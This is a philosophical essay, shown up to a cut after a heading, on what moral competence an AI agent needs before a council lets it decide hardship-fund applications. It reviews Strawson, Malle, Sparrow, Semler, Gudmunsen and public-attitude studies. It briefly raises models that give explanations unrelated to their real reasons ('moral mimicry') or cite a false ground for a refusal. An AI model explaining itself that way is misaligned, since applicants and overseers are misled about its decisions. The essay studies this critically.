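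People can expect the same things of whoever takes over a role only if the reasons for expecting them still hold. When a vending machine replaces a shop assistant, customers can no longer expect a polite greeting, but they can still expect the right change. Applicants were entitled to a fair hearing because the council had promised to consider their circumstances, they depended on the fund, and a wrong refusal could leave them without heating. Replacing the caseworkers doesn't change any of these reasons.

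The council could change some of these expectations by changing the fund. If it paid £150 to everyone below a certain income, nobody would be entitled to individual consideration, because the council would have abolished the role instead of giving it to a machine. If the council instead kept the rule about exceptional circumstances and printed a warning on the form that the agent might overlook them, applicants would predict worse treatment but still be entitled to the same treatment as before.

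The argument from autonomy also uses the premise about unforeseen cases, and the reasons for accepting it are the same. The argument from expectations adds that each applicant has a claim of her own. Suppose the agent makes fewer mistakes overall than the caseworkers did, but often refuses people because they write poor English. Someone refused for that reason still has a legitimate complaint, despite the better average. She can demand that her poor English not count against her, though she can't demand that the agent never make mistakes, since no caseworker met that standard.

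### Demands on something that cannot understand them

If applicants are entitled to a fair hearing, there must be someone or something they can expect it from. When a machine makes the decisions, it seems the obvious candidate. The usual objection is that nobody can demand anything of a machine that doesn't understand what a demand is.

Strawson's lecture supports the objection. People generally stop resenting someone they see as a small child or as having severe delusions, and think instead about how to manage, treat or train that person. Strawson called this the "objective attitude". Someone whose attitude to another person is wholly objective can fight or negotiate with him, but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him. This attitude seems right for a faulty hardship agent, which the council should correct or switch off. Malle and Scheutz, who have written together about what people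 expect of robots, add that blame can regulate a robot's behaviour only if the robot can learn from it.

*Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (2023) makes a separate argument, based on reciprocity. People share moral duties as equals who could, in principle, change places. A bank employee who assesses loans might one day apply for one, but a machine that assesses loans never will, so it cannot share moral duties with people. Similarly, the caseworkers at the hardship fund could easily become applicants, particularly if the agent takes their jobs, but the agent could not.

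These arguments give good reason to deny that the machine has duties. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) explain in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* that moral standards can still apply to it. They distinguish "ought-to-do" norms, about how agents should act, from "ought-to-be" norms, about what a thing should be like. For example, a clock ought to show the right time. A clock that runs slow is defective, though it has not neglected a duty, and its defects matter to what people ought to do. Clockmakers ought to make clocks that work, and shops ought to warn customers about unreliable ones.

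Laitinen and Sahlgren derive the norms for a machine from what a moral agent in its position would owe the people it could harm. The machine ought to be such that it treats them that way, and its designers, sellers, users and regulators have duties to bring this about. A caseworker would have a duty to the woman who left her husband not to put her in danger for the sake of a bank statement. The machine ought therefore to be such that it does not tell her to ask the bank for one. The developer ought to build it to behave that way, and the council ought to check that it does before using it.

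They focus mainly on human autonomy, and pair the ways one person can violate another's autonomy with norms for machines. For example, a person should not overrule an adult's judgement about what is best for her, so a machine ought to be one that doesn't do so either. The hardship agent would breach this norm if it sent a woman's payment straight to her landlord because it predicted she would spend the money badly.

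This answers the objection. The applicant's claim determines what the agent ought to be like, and people who can understand the claim have to make the agent like that, so she does not have to make the agent understand it. In much the same way, a hospital patient's ventilator ought to keep working although it owes the patient nothing.

A machine's duties may still differ from those of a person in the same role. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that people don't have to sacrifice themselves for others, while machines presumably have no right to preserve themselves. Applicants might therefore expect more of the agent than of a caseworker, who is allowed to go home at five and to hang up on someone who shouts at her.

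In other respects people will get less from the agent than from a caseworker, who can write to the father that she is sorry about his mother and mean it. The same words from the agent might lead him to believe, wrongly, that somebody felt sorry for him. According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, design decisions that make people more likely to mistake a machine for a moral agent are moral acts. The council would therefore be accountable for the tone of the agent's letters.

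### If the expectation binds the council

The organisation that deploys the machine is a better candidate. The council invited people to apply, and its staff can understand a complaint, apologise and change how the fund works. Susan and Michael Anderson, who also contributed to Poulsen and colleagues, would put the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour on its human designers and builders. That may be right when a product is faulty, but the council, not the designers of the general-purpose language model, decided to use it for hardship payments.

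Suppose, then, that applicants may demand a fair hearing only from the council. The agent's competence still matters, because the council has a duty to appoint a competent person or machine. If a hospital lets someone with no surgical training operate, it wrongs the patients, even if her first few operations go well. It would still wrong them if she had delusions and could not understand what she owed them. Similarly, the council would wrong applicants by giving their cases to an incompetent agent, whether or not the agent could owe them anything.

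The council could do its duty by finding a competent agent, keeping caseworkers for the difficult cases, or giving the agent a simpler job. The agent therefore needs moral competence only as long as it makes the decisions, which the argument from autonomy also implies. The council could not respond to a complaint by blaming the agent or its supplier, although it is harder to say who should answer for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

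The father's complaint would also change. If a caseworker refuses his application out of spite, he can resent her attitude to him. If the agent refuses it, probably nobody at the council has any attitude to him, because nobody there knows he exists. He can still resent the council's willingness to let something unfit decide his case.

Another answer is that the expectation applies to the whole practice of running the fund. Brey (2014) defends a "structural ethics", which studies how people and things together produce good or bad outcomes, as an alternative to calling artefacts moral agents. This helps with the woman who left her husband. Someone who examined only the agent might miss the danger to her, because it comes from the combination of the evidence rule, the bank's practice of posting statements and the agent's literal reading of the rule.

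But an applicant can't complain to a practice. If she expects a fair hearing from everyone involved, the council and the bank can each shift responsibility to the other. It makes more sense to judge the whole practice by whether applicants get a fair hearing, and to hold the council responsible for providing one. Other organisations would still have their own duties, such as the bank's duty to protect her address and correspondence.

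### How far machines should enter the practice

Behdadi and Munthe would set aside the long debate over whether a machine can be a moral agent. On what they call the standard view, moral agency requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness. Functionalists such as Floridi and Sanders require only that something interact with its surroundings, change its own state without immediate outside influence, and adapt how it does so in response to what happens.

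Behdadi and Munthe think the debate has stalled. Its participants use "moral agency" for different things, so they often disagree less than they suppose. The dispute also has little effect on practice. People recognise one another's minds only from what they can observe, so someone who believes that moral agency requires consciousness might still have reason to treat a sufficiently human-like machine as a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe propose asking instead how, and to what extent, machines should take part in practices that normally presuppose moral agency and responsibility. The answer should depend on factors such as the value of the machine's task, the harm it might do and the wider social effects of including it. They suggest that a very advanced machine's place in these practices might grow gradually, as a child's does. Strawson had noted that parents mix the objective attitude with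 ordinary demands and shift the balance as the child grows up.

This approach is useful for the hardship fund because the caseworkers' role contains several practices. Caseworkers weigh applications and give reasons for their decisions, but they also hear complaints, apologise and take the blame for mistakes. The council could let the agent weigh applications and explain its decisions while people do the rest, without deciding whether the agent is a moral agent.

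Behdadi and Munthe raise what they call the demarcation problem for their own proposal. A criterion strict enough to keep machines out of a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, and loosening the criterion to admit all of them may let in machines that don't belong. For example, if only those who can feel remorse may be responsible for others' welfare, the council might have to dismiss a careful caseworker who never feels any.

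The problem is most serious for practices such as blame, where excluding someone comes close to denying that they are a full member of the moral community. It is much less serious for roles. Someone who fails a driving test loses no moral standing, and neither does an applicant for a caseworker's job who turns out to be bad at it. A council can therefore apply one standard of competence to people and machines without worrying that some people will fall below it. Behdadi and Munthe do not say what that standard should be, so their proposal allows the competence requirement but does not establish it.

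### What people do expect of machines

The psychologist Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz describe the capacities that people expect of one another in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015). It proposes a framework and reports no new experiment. They divide moral competence into five parts:

- a system of norms
- a vocabulary for talking about them
- the ability to detect and judge violations, together with the emotions that go with this
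- the ability to make moral decisions and act on them
- the ability to communicate about morality, for example by criticising, justifying or apologising

Malle and Scheutz predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if it seems to have a system of norms and at least one of the other capacities. In studies they cite, people readily blamed robots for breaking norms, both in imagined scenarios and actual interaction. Malle and Scheutz expect few people to insist that a robot feel others' pain, as long as its decisions keep that pain low. But they think people would want it to express moral criticism with suitable intensity. A robot that coldly announced how much blame a man deserved for hitting a child could upset its human partner.

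Experiments show that people do not always expect the same conduct from machines as from humans. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) describes one by researchers at Brown, Harvard and Tufts. Participants read about a runaway train in a coal mine that would kill the four miners on board unless it was switched to a side track, where it would kill one person. A repairman stood at the switch in some versions and an advanced repair robot in others. Participants blamed the man for switching the train and the robot for failing to switch it. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people and found a slight difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The difference was larger in a later version in which the person on the side track was a relative of whoever stood at the switch.

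Their own experiments involved 5,904 people in the United States, with 150 to 200 in each condition. Some participants were told that a person had performed an action, and others that a machine had performed the same action. Participants judged machines mainly by the harm they perceived, but judged humans by perceived intentions as well. They were harder on machines when somebody suffered physical harm, and readier to excuse humans for obvious accidents. They were harder on humans for unfairness; in scenarios about hiring, university admissions and promotion, they judged a biased person more severely than a biased machine, but also gave a person more credit for correcting a bias. In scenarios from the creative industries, delegating work to an AI system tended to shift responsibility up the chain of command. It seems that many people would hold the council's managers responsible for the agent's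 decisions.

In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) studied moral compliance, their term for upholding rules that somebody else has set. In their first four experiments, participants read about a company that had put either an AI system or a human executive in charge of following ethical rules, then rated how likely they were to buy from the company on a scale from one to seven. In the banking experiment, the rating also covered whether the agent's conduct was appropriate.

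| Experiment | Participants | Business | AI in charge | Human in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 259 | Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| 2 | 203 | Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| 2 | 193 | T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| 3 | 299 | Banking | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | Athletic shoes, nothing said about the agent's past | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| 4 | | Athletic shoes, agent had earlier put profit before ethics | 3.49 | 3.19 |

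Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the preference for machines to people suspecting humans of ulterior motives more than they suspect machines. In the banking experiment, participants rated the AI's ulterior motives at 3.02 out of seven and the executive's at 4.36. If suspicion caused the preference, telling people that both agents had already put profit first should have removed it, but the preference hardly changed when the fourth experiment tested this. Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people's suspicion of humans is too deep-seated for such information to remove, and participants did go on suspecting the executive more. But something else may explain part of the preference.

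The fifth experiment matters most for the hardship fund because it compared moral decision-making with compliance. In it, 302 people judged whether an AI system or a human would produce more ethical outcomes at a clothing company, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher numbers favoured the AI. The average was 46.89 when the job was to apply existing rules on the treatment of workers, and 34.47 when it was to decide what the rules should be. People were therefore more willing to accept an AI system for compliance, but even there they did not prefer it on average. When explaining their answers, 52 per cent of the decision-making group said in some way that moral questions need a human, compared with 33 per cent of the compliance group.

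When the hardship agent checks savings against a limit, it is doing compliance work, but deciding whether a funeral and a broken boiler make "exceptional circumstances" is closer to moral decision-making. The public might therefore accept the agent for part of the job and reject it for the rest. The preference for AI in the first four experiments may not apply to the fund at all. The scenarios gave the human executive a financial reason to ignore the rules, whereas a caseworker gains nothing by refusing the father. The participants also answered as customers, and people who depend on a decision for food may judge differently from people choosing shoes.

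### Why these findings do not settle what people may demand

Hidalgo and colleagues call their book "strictly positive" because it describes how people judge machines and takes no position on how people should judge them. They studied only people living in the United States, and they warn that moral judgements vary between cultures and over time. Applicants' entitlement to a fair hearing should not depend on which people a researcher happened to survey.

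People can also expect too little or too much. Someone whom officials have treated carelessly for years may expect nothing better from the hardship fund, but a caseworker who throws away her application still wrongs her. If low expectations reduced what a council owed people, the council could escape some of its duties by treating them badly for long enough. Another applicant might expect the agent to grieve with him because its letters are warm, though he has no right to that.

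The finding about unfairness shows the danger of relying on public reactions. If people are less indignant at a biased machine than at a biased person, the council may receive fewer complaints after the agent replaces the caseworkers. But if the agent refuses a family because of the family's surname, they still go without heating, and they are just as entitled to a decision on the facts.

What people actually expect can still be evidence of what they may legitimately expect. People who depend on a service often know better than its designers what a fair hearing involves, so the council should ask applicants what they expect and why. An expectation can also become legitimate because somebody encouraged it. If the council advertises that it considers every application in full, people who send in their bank statements because of the advertisement have a further claim to have their applications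 read. The caseworkers may expect to keep their jobs because they were promised them or only because nobody has threatened those jobs before, so that expectation needs the same scrutiny.

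## What counts as moral competence in a machine

A hospital can check a surgeon's qualifications, but there is no equivalent for machines that decide hardship applications. A supplier that told a council its machine was morally competent could mean any of three things. A conduct standard requires the machine to reliably behave acceptably, whatever produces the behaviour. A sensitivity standard also requires the behaviour to depend on morally relevant considerations. An understanding standard requires the machine to grasp why those considerations matter and to act well for that reason.

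The definition in *Black Box Deployed* is close to the conduct standard. Haas and colleagues, as summarised by Libert and colleagues, require a machine to produce acceptable outputs for morally appropriate reasons. That could mean either sensitivity or understanding, depending on what it takes to act for a reason.

### One payment under each standard

If the agent grants a second payment to the father whose boiler has failed, the council, applying the conduct standard, would ask whether the payment was acceptable and whether the agent reliably makes acceptable decisions on such applications. An agent that decides by looking for the word "boiler" could pass if everyone who applied for help with heating that year used the word.

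The same agent would fail the sensitivity standard, because the word, not the cold house, affects its decision. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. The agent would have to notice that a baby in an unheated house is morally relevant, treat this as a reason for paying, and let it guide the decision, so that different facts could have led to a different result. An agent may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it might describe the baby in its notes as a reason to pay but still refuse because the record shows a payment in August.

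Semler bases the understanding standard on an account by the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why the father should get the money can follow another person's explanation, give one in her own words, and reason from the explanation to the conclusion and back, and she can do the same in similar cases. If the agent understood why a funeral can excuse an early second application, it could work out what to decide about a woman who spent her first payment on visiting her dying sister. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* adds that moral judgement requires some distance from one's own motivations. An agent ordered to clear the backlog would have to be able to wonder whether clearing it was right.

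Other philosophers think the agent must also care about the baby, or have some idea of what it is like to suffer. Much of the dispute about whether machines can understand morality is about whether to require this.

The conduct and sensitivity standards would be nearly equivalent if the council could check every possible application. Because it can't, the standard it chooses affects what evidence it should look for.

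### Malle's five components

Malle's list of five components describes moral competence in more detail. Schmiljun (2017), in *Robot Morality*, finds problems with every item. He takes Malle to mean that a robot is competent only if it has all five, although Malle himself says that a social robot should ideally have them all.

**Moral vocabulary** includes words for norms ("fair", "obligation"), for violations ("reckless", "knowingly") and for responses to violations ("blame", "forgiveness"). Schmiljun asks why a robot needs a human language when binary code is more precise. The hardship agent needs one because it has to write to applicants, and Malle and Scheutz's *Learning How to Behave* explains that moral vocabulary is mainly for communication. Schmiljun also asks a harder question, which is what guarantees that a robot will use moral words as people do when culture and history shape their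 meaning. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which helps with ordinary English. At the fund, however, years of caseworkers' decisions have given "exceptional" an additional meaning, which an agent with perfect English might not know.

**A system of norms.** Malle compares norms to the goals engineers already give robots, such as where to go and what to carry, but thinks norms are more complex because they depend on context and adjust to one another. Schmiljun objects that nobody knows how the human mind represents norms. He also asks whether designers should include every norm on the planet or work country by country. The machine's role narrows this choice, since the fund has its own rules and duties to applicants. Even so, Malle and Scheutz think it is impossible to program the whole network of human norms in advance, and recommend algorithms that let a robot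 learn the norms of the place where it works. They judged that robots of the time had "at best rudimentary" moral competence.

**Moral cognition and affect.** Malle distinguishes judging an event from judging an agent. A robot can judge an event just by registering that it violated a norm, but to judge an agent it must also consider the agent's causal role, intentions and state of mind. If an applicant leaves a bank account off the form, the omission breaks the evidence rule, but he was dishonest only if he left it off deliberately.

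Language models make such judgements inconsistently. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) varied how the narrator told each story and how the researchers asked for a verdict, but kept the moral conflict the same. The way the researchers asked affected the verdict, including, in many cases, whether the model blamed or exonerated the narrator. This matters at the fund because the applicant is always the one telling the story.

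Malle does not think emotion is important for building a robot that acts morally. Schmiljun thinks Malle neglects it, and cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's evidence that most human judgement is intuitive and emotional. But that evidence is about how people judge, and a machine might reach equally good judgements in another way.

**Moral decision and action.** Malle discusses this component mainly in terms of empathy and self-regulation, which people need because their own goals can conflict with the community's norms. Schmiljun replies that a robot without selfish goals would still face hard choices. A self-driving bus in an unavoidable accident must choose between its passengers and the people in the street. A target for clearing applications could distort the hardship agent's decisions as badly as the desire for a promotion or an early finish could distort a person's.

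**Moral communication.** Schmiljun doubts that a robot would have access to its own reasons when it has to explain itself, and worries that it might hide them if a higher norm required it. The concern also applies to language models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier evidence of "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. An agent could therefore write the father a courteous explanation unrelated to why it refused him.

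Schmiljun concludes that people would have to accept a robot with all five components as a person. This seems hasty because, on his own account, a person leads a self-determined life and can reflect on her own wishes. An agent could judge applications and explain its decisions without doing either.

### Moral judgement and codifiability

Malle and Scheutz think machines must learn norms because nobody can program them all in advance. In a 2015 article on autonomous weapons, the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from a similar starting point. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a critical essay on the article, sets out their argument:

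1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Machines therefore cannot exercise moral judgement.

They support the second premise by citing John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that general principles are part of moral judgement at all. Even philosophers who believe in principles often say that people need judgement to apply them.

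Purves and his co-authors leave open what moral judgement requires besides rules. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together. They think a programmed machine can have none of these, and rely partly on Hubert Dreyfus's argument that explicit instructions could never reproduce people's tacit knowledge.

The first premise is the weak one. *Should we stop killer robots* objects that a programmer does not have to state a machine's principles, because machine learning lets the machine draw its own from many examples. This objection has since become much stronger, because language models work without a list of principles stated by a programmer.

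A defender could answer that a trained model is still a program, and so a kind of code. The second premise would then have to mean that no computation could reproduce moral judgement, and McDowell's point about rules that people apply mechanically does not support so strong a claim. Semler similarly replies that if codifiability is the problem, it is a problem with one way of programming machines.

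### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and his co-authors have another argument, which would apply even if machines made moral decisions as well as people do:

1. Whoever makes life-or-death decisions in war should make them for the right reasons.
2. Machines cannot act for the right reasons.
3. There is therefore a strong moral reason not to let machines make these decisions.

Purves and his co-authors take the first premise from just war theory, which requires right intention, and support it with two examples. A sociopathic soldier obeys the laws of war but cannot appreciate moral reasons. A racist soldier kills only legitimate targets, but does so because he hates their ethnic group. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to fight. Purves and his co-authors accept that an army cannot screen out every sociopath, but they think a policy of deploying large numbers of them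 would be quite different. For the second premise, they argue that taking something as a reason requires an attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of an action, and that machines have no such attitudes.

A machine hates nobody, so the racist soldier is a poor comparison for it. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues from this that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is better to deploy than ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. Only ideal troops would be preferable in this respect. The council would likewise be replacing real caseworkers, any of whom might refuse someone out of spite, though a machine without malice can still be unfair.

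The sociopath is a closer comparison. He may make us uneasy partly because we doubt that someone who cares nothing for civilians would keep sparing them when nobody was watching. The sensitivity standard already covers that doubt, since it concerns how he would act if circumstances changed. If we knew he would spare them in all circumstances, the remaining unease would be about what kind of man he is.

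*Should we stop killer robots* compares a soldier with sound moral judgement who chooses the wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a machine that has no moral judgement and does so 5 per cent of the time. It is hard to insist on using the soldier, particularly on behalf of the people he would wrongly kill. Purves and his co-authors partly agree, because they think other considerations, such as a much better record of decisions, can outweigh their objection. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, rejects their argument as unsound. Even if it is sound, it does not justify a complete ban.

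### Sparrow's argument from the nature of ethics

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that the main obstacle to machines being moral is the nature of ethics, not the limits of computers. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he compares three people who take advice.

Adam's father is in a coma. If treatment stops, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If it continues, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, follows its suggestion and sleeps easily. Brian uses an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, and Charles follows a garage engineer's advice about his car.

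Brian and Charles behave sensibly, but Adam's thinking seems shallow. If the advice turns out to be wrong, Brian and Charles can take comfort in having used a good source. Adam cannot, because any remorse he feels will be about his own decision. Sparrow draws three claims from such cases:

- A moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, who cannot pass it to somebody else as Brian can pass on a calculation.
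- The weight of moral advice depends partly on the adviser's life and character. The same sentence can be profound when a wise person says it and banal on a tea towel.
- Remorse makes sense only for a being whose life guilt could blight or forgiveness transform, and whose face and body let others tell real remorse from pretence.

Machines have no such lives or bodies, so Sparrow concludes that their decisions are not decisions for the machines themselves and that machines cannot act ethically. He limits this conclusion to the foreseeable future but struggles to imagine it changing.

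The argument is persuasive about Adam, who should not hand over a decision about his own father, but less so about the hardship fund. A caseworker's decisions are hers only because of her job, and a colleague can take them over without wronging the applicants. And the father is asking the fund for money to repair a boiler, not for advice about how to live, so the caseworker doesn't need the moral authority that would give such advice weight. A caseworker who wrongly refused him might feel remorse, and that would be to her credit, but his right to a fair decision doesn't depend on how she feels.

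Sparrow accepts that machines will act in ethically charged situations, and that their choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect. But he denies that the machines are doing ethics. In his view, only the designers and users do ethics, and they are responsible for what the machine does, even in situations they could not anticipate. He thinks this may be a strong reason not to use AI where the stakes are high enough.

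### Functionalist replies

Functionalists define mental states by what they do, such as responding to information and leading to action. On this view, a machine could have moral beliefs or understanding without feeling anything. Semler defends this possibility by imagining a philosophical zombie, a being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. If the zombie harmed someone, it could explain why its action was wrong and offer compensation. Semler sees no clear reason to deny that it was responsible merely because it didn't know what being hurt feels like.

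A being without feelings could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, how it affects them, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough to work out one's obligations. People understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though they have no idea what an octopus feels. The philosopher Carissa Véliz would answer that these people have felt some pain themselves, and that a moral agent needs this minimum. Semler concedes that the claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, but asks why a minimum of experience would matter.

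Functionalists can also respond to Sparrow on remorse. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so they must be able to interpret people's blame and respond to it properly. An agent that changed how it handled evidence after endangering an applicant would do part of what remorse does in a person. Sparrow would deny that the change was remorse, but the change would still protect later applicants.

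Another functionalist reply is that nobody can observe the inner states in question. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, points out that requiring such states raises the problem of other minds, since people cannot directly verify even one another's experiences. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, develops this into the Epistemic Challenge. He argues that consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency because people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious.

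One objection is that people reasonably take other humans to be conscious, and another is that a condition can be real even if nobody can check it. Gudmunsen thinks he can answer both by restricting his claim to non-humans, because people do not know whether non-humans are conscious. This answers the first objection but does not clearly answer the second. A painting is a Vermeer only if Vermeer painted it, even if no evidence of who painted it survives. Similarly, the council could not use consciousness as an entry test because it is hard to observe, but consciousness may still be relevant.

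However, researchers can observe some of a machine's inner states by inspecting and altering its computations. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined 14 models using 73 pairs of closely matched moral prompts. In every model, the researchers could change the moral answer by copying the output of certain components from one version of a prompt into the other. These components might respond to moral content, to norms of any kind, including etiquette, or only to the word "morally", so the researchers added controls to distinguish these possibilities. This kind of work could help show what a model's decisions depend on, but not whether the model feels anything, so it is more useful for the sensitivity standard than for a standard that requires consciousness.

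### Gudmunsen on moral deference

Gudmunsen accepts that a machine could in principle respond to moral reasons, and he does not think it would have to be conscious, but he denies that any existing machine is a moral agent. One of his reasons is that many artificial systems depend on moral deference, accepting moral views on someone else's authority, and so are not responsible for what they do. He also argues that designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, and suggests that artificial organisms might one day evolve that autonomy.

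Adam defers to his app, and the app depends on the judgements of ethicists. A hardship agent that learned from old files would also depend on the caseworkers who decided them. That dependence does not necessarily make it incompetent. A trainee who copies an experienced colleague may decide the father's case correctly, but she will repeat the colleague's mistakes and have nothing to copy when a new kind of case arrives. If she can recognise need and danger for herself, it does not matter to applicants that she learned how from her colleague.

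Likewise, the agent is incompetent if deference leaves it able only to reproduce other people's verdicts, because its role includes cases nobody has decided before. But if its training has made it sensitive to the right considerations in new cases, it could be competent even though, on Gudmunsen's account, it would not be responsible.

### Whether right reasons matter to the applicant

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human combatant kills someone. The hardship fund makes it easier to see when reasons matter to the person affected.

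One caseworker might pay the father because a baby should not be cold, and another because her manager rewards quick approvals. The first deserves more credit, but that is a judgment about her, and the father gets the same money either way. The second caseworker's motive starts to matter to applicants if the manager begins to reward quick refusals, because she would then refuse people who need the money just as much. Applicants therefore have an interest in what a decision depends on, which is what the sensitivity standard covers.

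They have a similar interest in honest explanations. If the agent refuses the father because of his August payment but tells him he gave too little evidence, he will waste his appeal sending more bank statements. The agent must give the reason that determined its decision, although it need not feel anything about that reason.

Genuine understanding matters more when it is part of what the person needs. An agent could notice the man's comment that none of it will matter after the weekend and get him help quickly, but he may also need to talk to someone who cares whether he lives. Semler similarly argues that anyone who would exclude robot judges from sentencing has to explain what consciousness contributes to the decision. At the fund, that contribution is fairly easy to explain for the telephone call but much harder for most of the payments.

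### How the choice changes the competence requirement

If moral competence requires felt understanding and machines cannot have it, requiring competence would ban highly autonomous machines from taking over any role with morally charged cases that their designers cannot settle in advance. The council would have no reason to test agents for such a role, however good their decisions were, though it could still use software to check addresses. The ban would be permanent only if machines could never have felt understanding. If Hills's abilities are enough for competence, the requirement would not ban machines in principle, because a machine might learn to explain moral reasons and apply them to new cases.

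If acceptable conduct is enough, the requirement becomes a reliability standard like those for brakes or ventilators. The council would choose an acceptable error rate for the role and check whether the agent met it. This is practical and avoids disputes about machine minds. But the agent that relies on the word "boiler" could meet the standard, and the people it wrongly refused would discover the problem before anyone else did.

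The sensitivity standard suits the fund better. It requires both a good record and evidence about what the agent's decisions depend on, and a machine could in principle satisfy it. It also protects most of what applicants are entitled to expect from whoever decides. Its main drawback is that it could let a machine that cares about nobody decide whether a family has heating, which would be wrong if applicants are also entitled to goodwill.

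## How much competence a role demands

No caseworker notices everything that matters in every file, so a council that demanded perfect sensitivity from the agent would be holding it to a higher standard than any human caseworker meets. The council needs to set a lower standard, and how much lower depends on the role, because the same kind of mistake can annoy people in one job and kill someone in another.

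### Listing a role's moral demands

In *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Tasioulas counts a machine as functional only if it achieves a worthwhile goal reliably, without undue expense and "in a morally appropriate way". A machine fails the last condition if its normal operation violates moral norms, even if its designer never intended this. He also doubts that a short list of values could cover what matters. One of the Asilomar AI Principles, drawn up in 2017, mentions dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, but he sees no reason to leave out charity or respect for the natural environment.

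The council therefore has to look at the role itself to decide how much moral competence to require. It should ask whom the work can harm, how often situations arise that the rules don't cover, how much discretion the role gives, and whether anyone can reverse an error.

A decision at the hardship fund can harm people other than the applicant, such as the baby in the cold house or a later applicant who finds that the money has gone. Applicants are also easier to harm than most people, since anyone with savings to fall back on is ineligible.

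Records of past cases can show how often a role's rules fail to settle what to do. But a role where this rarely happens may still demand a lot of moral competence if people are in danger when it does.

Discretion is the authority to act on a judgement. A caseworker who notices the danger to the woman but has no power to waive the bank statements can only pass the file on. The council can make the role less demanding by giving the agent less discretion, but somebody else then has to decide the cases the agent can't.

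An appeal can overturn a refusal, and the council can sometimes recover a payment made by mistake, but nobody can undo a week without heating or take back an address once a violent man has read it. A reversible error also does lasting harm if nobody notices it, and people who are hungry, ill or ashamed may not appeal.

Doctronic, which is running a trial of automated prescription renewals in Utah, lowered the demands of a doctor's role by narrowing it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company limited its system to 191 commonly prescribed drugs, none of them injectable. The system can renew prescriptions but cannot start new ones. This role requires less competence than a doctor's whole job, but a bad renewal could still cause serious harm because the 191 drugs include psychiatric medications.

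### Four benchmarks

Once the council knows what the role demands, it needs something to compare the machine with. This could be the person the machine replaces, the average worker, the licensed professional or the best available alternative.

Requiring the agent to do at least as well as the twelve caseworkers it would replace would keep the service from getting worse, but the standard would then depend on who happens to hold the job. It could be low enough for a careless agent to meet or too high for a good one. Applicants were entitled to a fair hearing whichever caseworker opened the file, so the standard they can demand should not vary with the staff.

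An average removes that element of luck, but it includes people who do the job badly. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on safety standards for self-driving vehicles, the British government points out that the average includes distracted and drunk drivers, so a vehicle could be safer than average and still drive worse than the law requires of each person. The paper cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. Over 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, Waymo's vehicles had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers did. That is much better than average, but it does not show how the vehicles compare with sober, attentive drivers.

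A licensed professional has met a standard set for the role, regardless of how good her colleagues are. But a licence holder can be anything from barely adequate to excellent. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a benchmark far above an ordinary driving licence: a driver good enough to be admitted to training as a driving examiner. Many roles have no licence. A council that wanted to use a careful and competent caseworker as its benchmark for hardship payments would have to define one itself, perhaps as someone an experienced manager would trust to work unsupervised.

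The best available alternative is whatever else the council could do with the same money. It might hire more caseworkers, simplify the form, or have the agent prepare files for people to decide. When the alternatives are poor, a machine can meet this benchmark even if it is worse than a professional. According to Doctronic's proposal to Utah, all but five of the state's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least part of their area. For a patient who would otherwise run out of medicine, a system somewhat worse than a doctor may be much better than nothing. However, a council could abuse this comparison by dismissing its caseworkers, letting applications pile up and then showing that the agent is better than having no caseworkers. It should compare the agent with what it could reasonably provide.

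The professional benchmark is the best guide to the minimum competence that applicants can demand. Comparing a machine that meets this minimum with the best available alternative is more useful for deciding whether to switch to it. Being better than the average worker, or than the person who last held the job, doesn't establish that a machine meets the minimum or that switching to it is justified.

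### Arkin's argument about soldiers

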